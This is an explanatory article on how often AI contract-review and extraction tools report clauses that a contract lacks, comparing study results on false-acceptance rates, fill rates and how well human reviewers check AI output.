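- Lost attribution, in which someone's opinion became a plain fact. A senator's view of TikTok's dangers, for instance, turned into an undisputed statement about them.

In one of the more serious errors, ChatGPT claimed that US lawmakers meant the ban as a response to Chinese policy, but the document it cited contained no such claim.

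Omitting the source of a claim would be a serious error in contract review. A seller may promise that, "to the Seller's knowledge", nobody is suing the company. If a tool reports this as "No pending litigation", it presents one party's limited statement as fact, and a buyer could skip the court search that would have found a lawsuit.

The percentages are rough. One person judged all the answers, each question ran once per set of documents, and the tools date from mid-2025. NotebookLM's lead rests on 2 faulty answers out of 15, so it could be due to chance. Hagar and colleagues present their results as a guide to the types of error, not as precise rates. Invented facts were rare in these answers but may be more common in extraction tables, because a question about arguments calls for interpretation, whereas a liability cap field requires a figure.

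### True in the world but not in the document

Suppose the tool reports that the supplier is a Delaware corporation. The agreement doesn't mention this, but the public register confirms it. Researchers use two standards that give opposite verdicts on such an entry. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define them as follows:

- **Faithfulness:** an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference text doesn't support.
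- **Factual correctness:** an answer fails only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference text, or a specific claim that is false.

The Delaware entry is factually correct but unfaithful to its source. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of AI-written summaries, gives a similar example. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. The terms have caused confusion, since *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers measured "factuality" against the source and others against the world.

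Valjakka and colleagues argue for factual correctness as the standard in general-knowledge quizzes, where a true extra detail does no harm, but they accept that faithfulness is often the right standard for answers based on a supplied document. By that standard, an entry in an extraction table is an error if the contract doesn't support it, even if the entry is true.

This matters because people act on what a contract leaves out. A court might decide that Delaware law applies to the services agreement, but the parties would have to argue for that result. A table that lists Delaware wrongly indicates that they have already agreed on it.

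A discrepancy between a document and the facts can also be the most useful finding. "Jaris Exhibition" may well be the company's real name, but a tool that fixes the spelling hides an error in the signed contract that a lawyer would want to know about so that the parties can correct it.

Outside knowledge is also hard to verify from the contract and may be out of date, for example if a company has changed its name since the model was trained. If GPT-3.5 had expanded "VS" to "VirtualScopics", it would have named the right company, but a reader could not have confirmed that from the clause.

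### Can a review do without inference?

A tool that only copied text would be safer but much less useful. For example, one of Haque and Singh's clauses lets a party terminate "at any time" on 60 days' written notice. A reviewer who asks whether the contract allows termination for convenience (without a reason) wants the answer "yes", although the clause doesn't use that phrase. *A Few Good Clauses* explicitly includes fields whose answers the contract may state or imply.

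Strict checks can also remove correct answers. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts facts from scientific reviews and blanks any value it can't match to a passage. This check often deleted correct values, typically because the evidence was spread over several sentences or needed light abstraction. A contract tool with the same rule might delete the services agreement's end date because that date depends on both a start date and a term.

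These are good reasons to allow inferences, but not to present them as text found in the document. Hagar and colleagues ask developers to mark interpretation separately from extraction, which would keep the end date in the table and warn the reader about Delaware.

It is hard to decide which entries need a warning. Almost every yes-or-no field involves some interpretation, and readers would soon ignore a label that appeared on most of the table. A practical test is whether the passages behind an entry are enough to settle it. The 60-day clause settles whether a party can terminate without a reason, so the tool only needs to show the clause. The start date and term settle the end date once the tool also gives its counting rule. The notice addresses do not settle the governing law, so "Delaware" should appear only as a guess, if at all.

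## How often tools report clauses that are not there

A tool can read the whole contract, have a way to report that a clause is missing, and still report a clause that isn't there. The best measurements of how often this happens use the CUAD contracts.

### Four models on 510 contracts

Yadav and Gurugubelli gave four models the full text of all 510 CUAD contracts and asked about 41 types of clause. For each type, the models had to return a JSON entry with a true-or-false field for marking the clause as absent, so they never had to invent a clause to fit the schema. The prompt also told them to use only the contract's text. Each model processed every contract three times.

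The audit produced 249,252 answers, with some outputs missing. It was smaller than that number suggests, because it asked only 20,910 different questions (510 × 41), each up to 12 times. The error rates barely changed from one run to the next.

The table gives each model's FAR (the share of absent clauses reported as present) and FRR (the share of present clauses reported as absent), in percent.

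| Model | FAR | FRR | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 18.0 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4 | 10.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1 | 4.5 | 85.6 |

The model with the fewest false acceptances missed the most real clauses, and the order of all four models reverses between the first two columns. This suggests that the models differ more in how readily they report that a clause is present than in how well they read contracts.

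Accuracy scores hide this trade-off. Llama has the highest score because it seldom reports a clause and about two-thirds of the questions concern absent clauses. But on the five clause types that involve numbers, such as caps on liability and minimum orders, Llama missed 52.8 percent of the clauses in the contracts.

### Real text under the wrong heading

In this audit, a false acceptance occurs when a model reports a type of clause that CUAD's annotators did not find in the contract. FAR counts both wording the model invented and real passages it quoted under the wrong heading.

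Contracts contain many passages that invite the second mistake. Yadav and Gurugubelli's prompt warned the models about several of them:

- A clause that only excludes certain kinds of damages, such as indirect losses, is typically not a cap on liability unless it also sets a maximum.
- A clause that denies liability for liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance for a breach) is the opposite of a liquidated damages clause.
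- A minimum purchase is not a volume restriction, which sets a level of use above which one party must pay more or get consent.

A model that ignored the first warning would return genuine contract text and still raise its FAR.

*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) shows that FAR can be high even when a tool cannot invent text. Tekin, an independent researcher, tested an older model that can only mark passages in a contract. On CUAD's 102 test contracts, the model returned at least one passage for 1,335 of the 2,938 questions with no labelled clause, an FAR of 45.4 percent.

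How often a tool reports absent clauses depends heavily on its cutoff for accepting a match. Tekin set the cutoff for each clause type to find 90 percent of the relevant passages, and used the lowest available cutoff where the model couldn't reach that target. That cutoff was too low to reject weak matches, and the model reported a minimum purchase commitment in all 70 contracts that lacked one. It reported a cap on liability in 33 percent of the contracts without one, and never reported a governing-law clause that was absent. However, only 19 contracts lacked a governing-law clause, so the true rate for that clause could be as high as 17 percent.

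Searching each contract for the model's exact words would help separate invented clauses from misplaced ones. Yadav and Gurugubelli do not report this split, so their figures of 8 to 19 percent are best read as an upper limit on how often the models invented a clause of a type the contract lacked. Either error gives a false answer to someone who reads only the table, but a misplaced clause is much easier to catch if the tool shows the passage behind it.

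Some answers counted as false acceptances may be correct. Suppose annotators missed a clause in 20 of every 1,000 cases where they recorded none. A model that made no mistakes would find those 20 clauses and get an FAR of 2 percent. CUAD's repeated checks should have kept such omissions rare, but Tekin had no lawyer re-examine the model's errors, and Yadav and Gurugubelli do not report that anyone re-examined theirs.

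### Wrong content in clauses that exist

When a model correctly reported that a clause was present, Yadav and Gurugubelli used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare the answer with the annotators' text. Any difference in amounts, dates, exceptions or verbs such as "shall" and "may" counted as an error. By this standard, each model got the content wrong in 51 to 57 percent of the clauses it had correctly detected.

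The rate varied much more by clause type than by model. The 41 types fall into four groups: 5 numeric, 27 about obligations and rights, 3 factual (such as governing law) and 6 about dates and periods. The table gives the percentage of detected clauses with wrong content.

| Model | Numeric | Obligations and rights | Factual | Dates and periods | Risk Direction Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
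| GPT-5.2 | 70.3 | 64.8 | 44.3 | 29.7 | +0.161 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.5 | 67.3 | 36.0 | 29.5 | −0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 73.6 | 46.9 | 35.1 | −0.190 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.8 | 69.1 | 39.3 | 29.0 | −0.202 |

Dates are probably easier because the answer is often a single value, while an obligation can include conditions, exceptions and limits that the model must also report. Yadav and Gurugubelli blame the numeric errors on models' expectations about common amounts, such as caps of $5 million or $10 million. This explanation fits the evidence that models predict missing clauses well, but the audit didn't test it. An answer about a numeric clause can also be wrong under this standard if the model quotes a cap correctly but leaves out an exception to it.

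The last column of the table shows whether a model tends to add conditions or drop them:

Risk Direction Index = share of content errors that add a condition − share that drop one

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 32B have nearly the same overall rate of content errors, about 52 percent, but a user would need to look for different mistakes from each. For GPT-5.2, 21 percent of the content errors added a condition and about 5 percent dropped one, a difference of +0.161. For Qwen3 32B, about 3.5 percent added a condition and 23.7 percent dropped one, a difference of −0.202. Qwen might drop "within 50 miles" from a ban on competing with a former employer, while GPT-5.2 might report a limit that the clause doesn't contain.

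The index covers only errors inside clauses that exist, so it doesn't measure how often a model invents a whole clause. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest FAR of the four models but an index close to zero. Most content errors don't affect the index either, because the judge classed 62 to 71 percent of them as errors of scope, which have no clear direction.

Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that a positive index is safer for compliance work because a reviewer can see an added condition and reject it. But the reviewer would have to compare the entry with the clause to spot the addition, and that comparison would also reveal a dropped condition.

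This second table depends on one judge, and nobody checked its verdicts against a lawyer's. The published prompt gives the judge the model's answer and the annotators' text but not the contract, so if a model accurately quoted an exception that the annotators hadn't highlighted, the judge could mark it as an added condition. GPT-5.2's positive score could therefore partly reflect longer quotations. The FAR and FRR figures don't have this problem, because they come from comparing the model's present-or-absent answers with CUAD's labels.

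### ContractEval and the missing error rate

*ContractEval* (Liu et al.) asked 19 earlier models to copy out the sentences that "directly address or relate to" a question, or to reply "no related clause". It reports how often a model gave that reply when the contract did have the clause. It does not report how often a model copied out sentences when the contract had no related clause, which is the error that matters for fabrication.

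Their other scores imply it, though. They give both F1 and F2, which combine precision (P) and recall (R) in different proportions:

- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)
- F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

These are two equations with two unknowns, so the published scores determine P and R. Because 30 percent of the questions have a clause and 70 percent do not, the false-acceptance rate follows:

FAR = 0.3 × R × (1/P − 1) ÷ 0.7

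GPT-4.1, for example, had an F1 of 0.641 and an F2 of 0.672, which imply a precision of about 0.60, a recall of about 0.69 and an FAR of about 20 percent. This assumes that Liu and colleagues computed both scores over all the questions together. The table shows the results for seven of their test configurations, in percent.

| Model | Implied FAR | Present clauses answered "no related clause" |
| --- | --- | --- |
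| Qwen3 8B | 6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B with extended reasoning | 14 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85 | 0.0 |

The trade-off is even clearer here than in the later audit. Gemma 3 4B's implied FAR suggests that it scored zero in the last column because it returned some text for nearly every question, whether or not the contract had an answer. Liu and colleagues call the zero an impressive result for a small model.

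Liu and colleagues call false "no related clause" replies laziness and recommend reducing them. If a developer did this only by making a model answer more often, false acceptances would replace the omissions. Extended reasoning had roughly this effect on Qwen3 8B. It cut omissions by more than half and more than doubled the implied false acceptance rate (FAR).

A false acceptance can be real text under the wrong heading, as in Yadav and Gurugubelli's audit. Liu and colleagues' prompt makes this likely, because a sentence can "relate to" a question about liability caps without setting a cap.

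Models can also answer "no" when the relevant clause is missing. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) asked models to apply 58 scenarios to 10 contracts and decide whether each contract covered the claim, denied it or did not address it. The most common disagreement with the answer key was treating a contract with no relevant clause as denying the claim. The practical result might sometimes be the same, since a claimant usually needs a clause to rely on. But for a field such as "Is consent needed to assign the contract?", "no" and "not addressed" can have different legal consequences.

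### Documents with a known answer key

With real contracts, there is always some doubt about which clauses are absent. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoided this by filling a database with invented facts and using templates to turn them into documents. For a set of leases, the database records the parties, dates and amounts, and which clauses each lease has and lacks (Roig, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, 2026). A program can then score the answers against the database, without annotators or a judge.

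Two kinds of question test for fabrication. The first is about a person, company or other entity that appears in none of the documents, such as the rent paid by a nonexistent tenant. The second is about an optional field that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease that doesn't mention pets. Roig pools the two kinds, although the second is closer to a question about a missing contract clause.

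Roig tested 35 open models on document sets of 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), 128,000 tokens and 200,000 tokens. Each model ran eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. In all, the models processed 172 billion tokens.

The table shows the percentage of these questions that some of the models answered with a fabrication, at whichever temperature gave the lowest rate.

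| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens, and the median model fabricated about 25 percent of the time. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested fabricated more than 10 percent of the time.

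Those two results make length look more harmful than it was for some models. Only 11 models ran at 200,000 tokens, and the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 were not among them. Qwen3 Next ran at every length and got worse by only 3 percentage points. GLM 4.6, however, went from one of the best models to one that fabricated most of the time, and a buyer who tested it only on short inputs would not have seen this.

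Roig also increased the length by adding more documents, so the results apply most directly to a tool that puts many contracts into one prompt. Length could matter less in a single 200-page credit agreement, which contains fewer similar parties and amounts to confuse.

Many developers set the temperature to zero in the hope of more factual answers. Roig concludes that this can increase fabrication for most models, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. A higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, and zero gave the lowest in the other 42, or 47 percent. Because the study tested three higher temperatures, zero would have had the lowest rate in only about a quarter of the combinations if temperature made no difference.

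A temperature of zero had a clearer drawback with long inputs, because some models repeated themselves until they hit the output limit. GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59 percent of its answers at 200,000 tokens and a temperature of zero, but in 0.05 percent at a temperature of 1. In a review tool, this failure would at least be visible.

### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Roig's most useful result for someone choosing a model is that models that find facts equally well can fabricate at very different rates. At their best settings, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both found about 91 percent of the facts that were in the documents. But GLM 4.5 Air fabricated an answer to 3 percent of the questions about missing information, and Llama to 50 percent, a difference that would not appear in a test made up only of answerable questions.

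Roig is right that finding facts and resisting fabrication are distinct abilities, but the published scores for all 35 models show a fairly strong correlation between them, not the weak one Roig describes. Ranking the models by each ability gives two rankings with a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Much of this correlation comes from small models that do badly at both. A buyer would probably choose from the 21 models that found at least 88 percent of the facts, and the fabrication rate in that group still ranged from 2 to 53 percent.

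A model's developer predicted its fabrication rate better than its size did. Llama 3.1 fabricated often in its 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions, with a rate of 27 percent for the largest. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication depends mainly on training, which is plausible, but the study compared finished models and could not isolate the effect of any part of their training.

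Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses, and nobody has independently repeated the study. The tests also left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which many commercial products use.

### Why the rates differ so much

The rate in these studies ranges from about 1 percent to 85 percent, and it reached 100 percent in some models with Usman's required forms. Differences between models explain part of this range, but the same model's rate can also vary widely depending on the question and the form.

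Two models appear in both Roig's study and Yadav and Gurugubelli's audit. Llama 3.3 70B fabricated 42 percent of the time on Roig's shortest set of documents, even at its best setting, but had an FAR of only 7.7 percent in the audit. For Qwen3 32B, the rates were 21 and 13.4 percent. The rates may be lower in the audit because its models read one contract at a time, while Roig's had to search a set of documents. That difference may have mattered more than the questions themselves, which seem harder in the audit. A contract with no cap on liability may still have a page of clauses about liability that look like an answer, while a name that appears in no document has no obvious substitute.

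Accuracy also depends on how precisely a question describes its target. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of court opinions, each paired with a one-line claim, and asked whether the opinion supported the claim, contradicted it or contained too little information to settle it. The best models were right up to 97 percent of the time. A specific claim identifies exactly what to look for, whereas "cap on liability" covers many possible clauses.

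Even so, the models in that test were worse at detecting missing support than contradictions. They did worst on claims citing a relevant precedent that the court had never mentioned. Demir and Canbaz generated the claims with a language model, so some of the errors may be easier to spot than a lawyer's, but the result fits the attention hypothesis described earlier.

The instructions also change the rate. Yadav and Gurugubelli defined each clause type and listed common lookalikes, while Liu and colleagues asked for anything related to the question. GPT-5.2 had a FAR of 12 percent in the first study and GPT-4.1 had an implied 20 percent in the second, but this difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models improved, because the newer model also had the stricter prompt.

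### Commercial products and newer models

People who buy a review product need to know how often the whole product, including its text conversion, search and checks, reports clauses that aren't there. The best-known outside comparison, published in February 2025 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, doesn't give that rate. Vals AI tested CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Oliver on tasks supplied by law firms, and gave the same tasks to lawyers who didn't know they were part of a study.

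The extraction test had 30 questions about 29 documents. The scores, in percent, combine the results of 204 separate checks:

| | Data extraction score |
| --- | --- |
| Harvey Assistant | 75.1 |
| CoCounsel | 73.2 |
| Lawyers | 71.1 |
| Vincent AI | 69.2 |
| Oliver | 64.0 |

The top two tools and the lawyers are too close to rank, given margins of error of about 3 points. Most questions asked for specific information, such as the text of the assignment clause, so the test mainly measured whether the tools could find text that existed. Vals AI also told the tools to return only the extracted text with no explanation, which would leave little room for a caveat if the text were missing.

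The main error Vals AI describes is incomplete extraction. When a document had three separate disclaimers of warranties, every tool found at least one, but none found all three. Vals AI has a business relationship with at least one of the vendors, and vendors could withdraw from any task before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from all the tasks in the report, so the published scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

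One test question shows how hard it can be to agree on whether a clause exists. Waisberg reports in *'Missed-MFN-Gate' and AI Contract Review* that three of the four tools missed a "most favoured nation" clause, which entitles a customer to terms as good as any other customer's. The lawyer and CoCounsel found it. The clause promised access to the supplier's staff "no less favorable" than other customers received.

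Waisberg, whose company Zuva sells a competing tool, calls this a standard clause of its kind. When he asked GPT-4o about the same contract, it first replied that there was no such clause. Later the same day, it quoted the sentence but described it as only the closest thing to such a clause, because it covered staff and not prices. It also listed several provisions on fees and benchmarking as related.

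A benchmark's annotators would have to decide whether that sentence counts. If they counted it, as Waisberg did, a tool that missed it would be marked as making an omission. If they rejected it, as GPT-4o did, a tool that reported it would be marked as making a false acceptance, even though every word was in the contract.

Vendors also publish their own evaluations. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes one in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is the Thomson Reuters executive responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, so this was not an independent test. Performance on complex legal tasks also doesn't show how often the product reports a clause that a contract lacks.

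No published study appears to give a false-acceptance rate for any commercial review product, or for any model released since mid-2026. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from earlier in 2026, had a rate of 15.4 percent when Yadav and Gurugubelli ran it on 120 of the CUAD contracts. The newest closed models with a published rate on those contracts are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and both now have successors. The successors may fabricate less, but a buyer can't assume so, because GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images more often than GPT-5.1 did.

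## Why the output looks most complete where it is most wrong

The false-acceptance rate measures how often a tool reports a clause as present when the contract lacks it. A reader of the finished table doesn't know which clauses the contract lacks, so they need to know what share of the reported clauses are false. That share depends on the contract as well as the tool.

### From error rates to false findings

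Suppose a tool looks for 41 types of clause in a contract that contains *p* of them and lacks the other *a*. On average it correctly reports (1 − FRR) × *p* clauses and falsely reports FAR × *a*. The share of its findings that are false is therefore

FAR·*a* ÷ [FAR·*a* + (1 − FRR)·*p*]

In the CUAD audit by Yadav and Gurugubelli, GPT-5.2 had an FAR of 11.8 percent and an FRR of 11.6 percent. The table applies those rates to three contracts.

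| Clauses present | Clauses absent | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 11 | 26.5 | 1.3 | 5% |
| 13 | 28 | 11.5 | 3.3 | 22% |
| 8 | 33 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 36% |

The model is equally error-prone in all three rows, but the sparse contract gives it more chances to report something false and fewer to report something true. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, since even an accurate test can produce more false positives than true positives.

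The middle row is close to the average CUAD contract, since the published accuracy figures imply that about 32 percent of the clauses, or 13 of 41, were present. Two other columns in the same results are consistent with the 22 percent. By the audit's strict standard, 51.8 percent of the clauses that GPT-5.2 correctly detected had wrong content. With false findings included, 62.4 percent of its reported findings were wrong. Both figures can hold only if false findings make up (62.4 − 51.8) ÷ (100 − 51.8), or 22 percent, of those findings.

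The calculation assumes that the two rates are the same for every contract, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A short contract with few clauses probably also has fewer passages that resemble the missing ones, which would lower its FAR. But the FAR would have to fall to about 1 percent for the sparse contract's table to be as reliable as the full contract's.

A false finding can also be a real passage under the wrong heading, so the share of entries with made-up text could be much lower than 36 percent.

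Few tables for sparse contracts would be free of false findings. If errors were independent, the chance of a table with none would be 0.882¹¹, or 25 percent, for the contract with 30 clauses, and 0.882³³, or about 2 percent, for the contract with eight.

### Why fill rate misleads

An obvious way to judge an extraction tool is by its fill rate, the share of fields it fills. A correct table for the contract with eight clauses has 33 blanks and a fill rate of 20 percent. At GPT-5.2's rates, the tool would fill about 11 fields, or 27 percent, while missing one of the eight real clauses. Every fabrication replaces a blank with an entry, so a reader who counts blanks as failures will think the table has improved.

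The same thing happens when a buyer compares tools. The next table applies the four models' published error rates to the average CUAD contract, which has a correct fill rate of 32 percent.

| Model | Fill rate | Share of findings that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 30% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 17% |

A buyer who ranks these models by fill rate also ranks them by how often they report clauses that aren't there. Gemini deserves some of its lead because it misses the fewest real clauses, but the fill rate doesn't separate those extra true findings from the false ones.

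Even a correct fill rate is weak evidence that the output is accurate. Llama's fill rate is within a point of the right figure because its errors nearly cancel out. On average, it misses 2.4 real clauses per contract and reports 2.1 that aren't there.

The contract with 30 clauses has both the fullest table and the most reliable one, so a full table isn't a warning sign in itself. But the table for the sparse contract is fuller than it should be, and the reader has no correct figure to compare it with. If the schema had no escape value and the model complied with it, the fill rate would be 100 percent, and at least 33 of the 41 entries would be false.

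### Invented clauses are tidier than real ones

Real clauses contain exceptions and cross-references that the parties negotiated. Yadav and Gurugubelli describe a supplier that must indemnify a buyer "except as provided in Section 4.2", and only for products made before a certain date. The commentary on Mondaq describes a licence that appears to assign intellectual property broadly, but a definition three cross-references away limits the assignment to improvements made in the first contract year.

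A model that invents a liability cap has no Section 4.2 to refer to. It writes what such contracts typically say, and the typical version is short. Here are two possible entries for the same field, both made up for illustration:

| Origin of the entry | Cap on liability |
| --- | --- |
| Real clause, reported faithfully | Fees paid in the 12 months before the claim, except for fraud, breach of section 9 and sums due under Schedule 2 |
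| Invented clause | Twelve months' fees ($240,000) |

The invented entry is easier to read than the true one, and easier to compare with other contracts in a spreadsheet. A reviewer with time to query only one of them would probably choose the true one.

This is an inference from how the two entries arise, and it doesn't always hold. Models sometimes invent conditions too, and a tool that drops the exceptions from real clauses makes true entries look just as tidy. Reviewers therefore can't identify fabrications by their neatness, though it may explain why they rarely question them.

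The Mondaq commentary makes the same point about whole reports, arguing that partners who would examine every line of a junior lawyer's memo skim a polished one from an AI tool. There is little evidence that polished wording has this effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept wrong output, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

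*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest legal evidence, from three experiments with 288 people in total. In an account for Stuff, the researchers report that participants who didn't know the source of some legal advice were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on a lawyer's. They suggest ChatGPT's more complex language may be one reason. However, the participants were members of the public choosing between pieces of advice, so a lawyer checking a table might react differently.

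### The cost of checking an entry

A reviewer can confirm a true finding by reading the passage behind it, but has to search the whole contract to refute an invented one, because the clause could be on any page. The table lists all the cases, assuming the tool shows the passage it used whenever there is one.

| Entry | What the contract contains | What the reviewer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | The clause | Read one passage |
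| Value | A similar passage, wrongly labelled | Read one passage and know how the field is defined |
| Value | Nothing of the kind | Search the whole contract |
| Blank | The clause | Search until it turns up |
| Blank | Nothing of the kind | Search the whole contract |

In the second case, the reviewer can reject the entry from the passage alone, but must still search the rest of the contract to find out whether it contains the right clause.

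A field left blank takes as much work to verify as one with an invented value. But a reader can see that the blank has no source passage, while the invented value looks as though a quick check would confirm it.

A reviewer who stops partway through a contract without finding a clause can't tell whether the clause is invented or on a page they haven't read. At GPT-5.2's rates, an entry for the contract with eight clauses has a 64 percent chance of being true. If the clause was equally likely to be anywhere in the contract, reading half without finding it lowers that chance only to just under half.

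A reviewer can check all 41 fields in one careful reading of the contract, but that amounts to reviewing it without the tool. In an acquisition with 1,500 documents, reviewers use the tool to avoid that work.

A fabrication is easier to expose when it includes a quotation, because a computer can check in seconds whether the quoted words are in the contract. If they aren't, the quotation is false, but another clause could still impose a cap in different words.

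Yadav and Gurugubelli's view that reviewers can easily reject added conditions holds when the clause exists, the tool links the value to its passage, and the reviewer opens the link. It fails for an invented clause, which has no passage to open, and for a bare table of values, where an added condition looks the same as a real one. Even then, an addition gives the reviewer an entry to question, which an omission does not.

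### How people check AI output

People tend to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which is called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

Users also become more likely to defer to an output as it gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software, cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. If both findings carry over to contracts, reviewers will be especially likely to accept an invented clause, because disproving it takes as much work as reviewing the contract without help.

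#### Checking extracted values

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like checking an extraction table. The researchers showed 2,784 US crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and participants had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves and planted several kinds of errors.

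Participants caught 82 percent of the errors in which a digit was wrong and about 77 percent of those in which the value came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The 31 percent figure is the most relevant to contracts, because real text under the wrong heading is this type of error. A reviewer who opens the passage behind a supposed liability cap will find a real clause about liability. To reject it, the reviewer has to know that a clause excluding indirect losses doesn't set a maximum.

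Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer values as wrong than the others, so they accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Corrections take a contract reviewer more work, since replacing an invented cap with "not in the document" requires a full search. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors.

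These participants had an easier task than a contract reviewer because they could see the whole table on one screen. Beck and colleagues give no separate result for figures that a report didn't disclose. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

#### Doctors with wrong advice

Experts also follow wrong suggestions. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

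Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These scores are averages over six cases, and the flawed advice contained errors in three of them. If the errors affected only those three cases, the drop in them was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the advice was optional and that about 70 percent of the participants consulted it. Training didn't prevent the problem, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped.

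Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all deliberately correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. A review that starts with full, standard contracts could build trust in the same way before the tool reaches a sparse one.

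#### Citations that reassure

Many tools display a source next to each answer so that users can check it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how people respond to such citations. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were web addresses taken at random from other people's questions.

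Citations raised trust even when they were random, although valid ones raised it more. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 percent), and a check required only hovering over a number to see the address. The participants had little reason to care whether the answers were right, so lawyers would presumably check more often.

Looking at the source doesn't always help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

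Overall, the system helped. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers while abandoning 23 right ones. The harm was concentrated in cases where a doctor had been right, the system was wrong, and a source appeared to support it:

| Did a source appear to support the wrong answer? | Doctors who kept their correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| No | 23 of 25 (92%) |
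| Yes | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the apparent support at random, so the questions with convincing but misleading sources may have been harder in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a displayed passage can give only limited reassurance. If a tool reports that Delaware law governs and shows the Delaware notice addresses, a hurried reader may accept the addresses as support.

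#### Lawyers and law students

The evidence from law is less direct. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which law students did six legal tasks. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources, had about as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI. Those who used o1-preview, an early reasoning model, handed in work with new hallucinations. The students could have removed them, but the trial didn't separately measure how well they checked.

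Time pressure may make checking worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes another trial with about 100 law students. Participants had 20 minutes to revise a memo with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many of the memos became slightly worse. But on an earlier memo, students who had used AI, with up to 75 minutes to write, did better than those who had worked without it.

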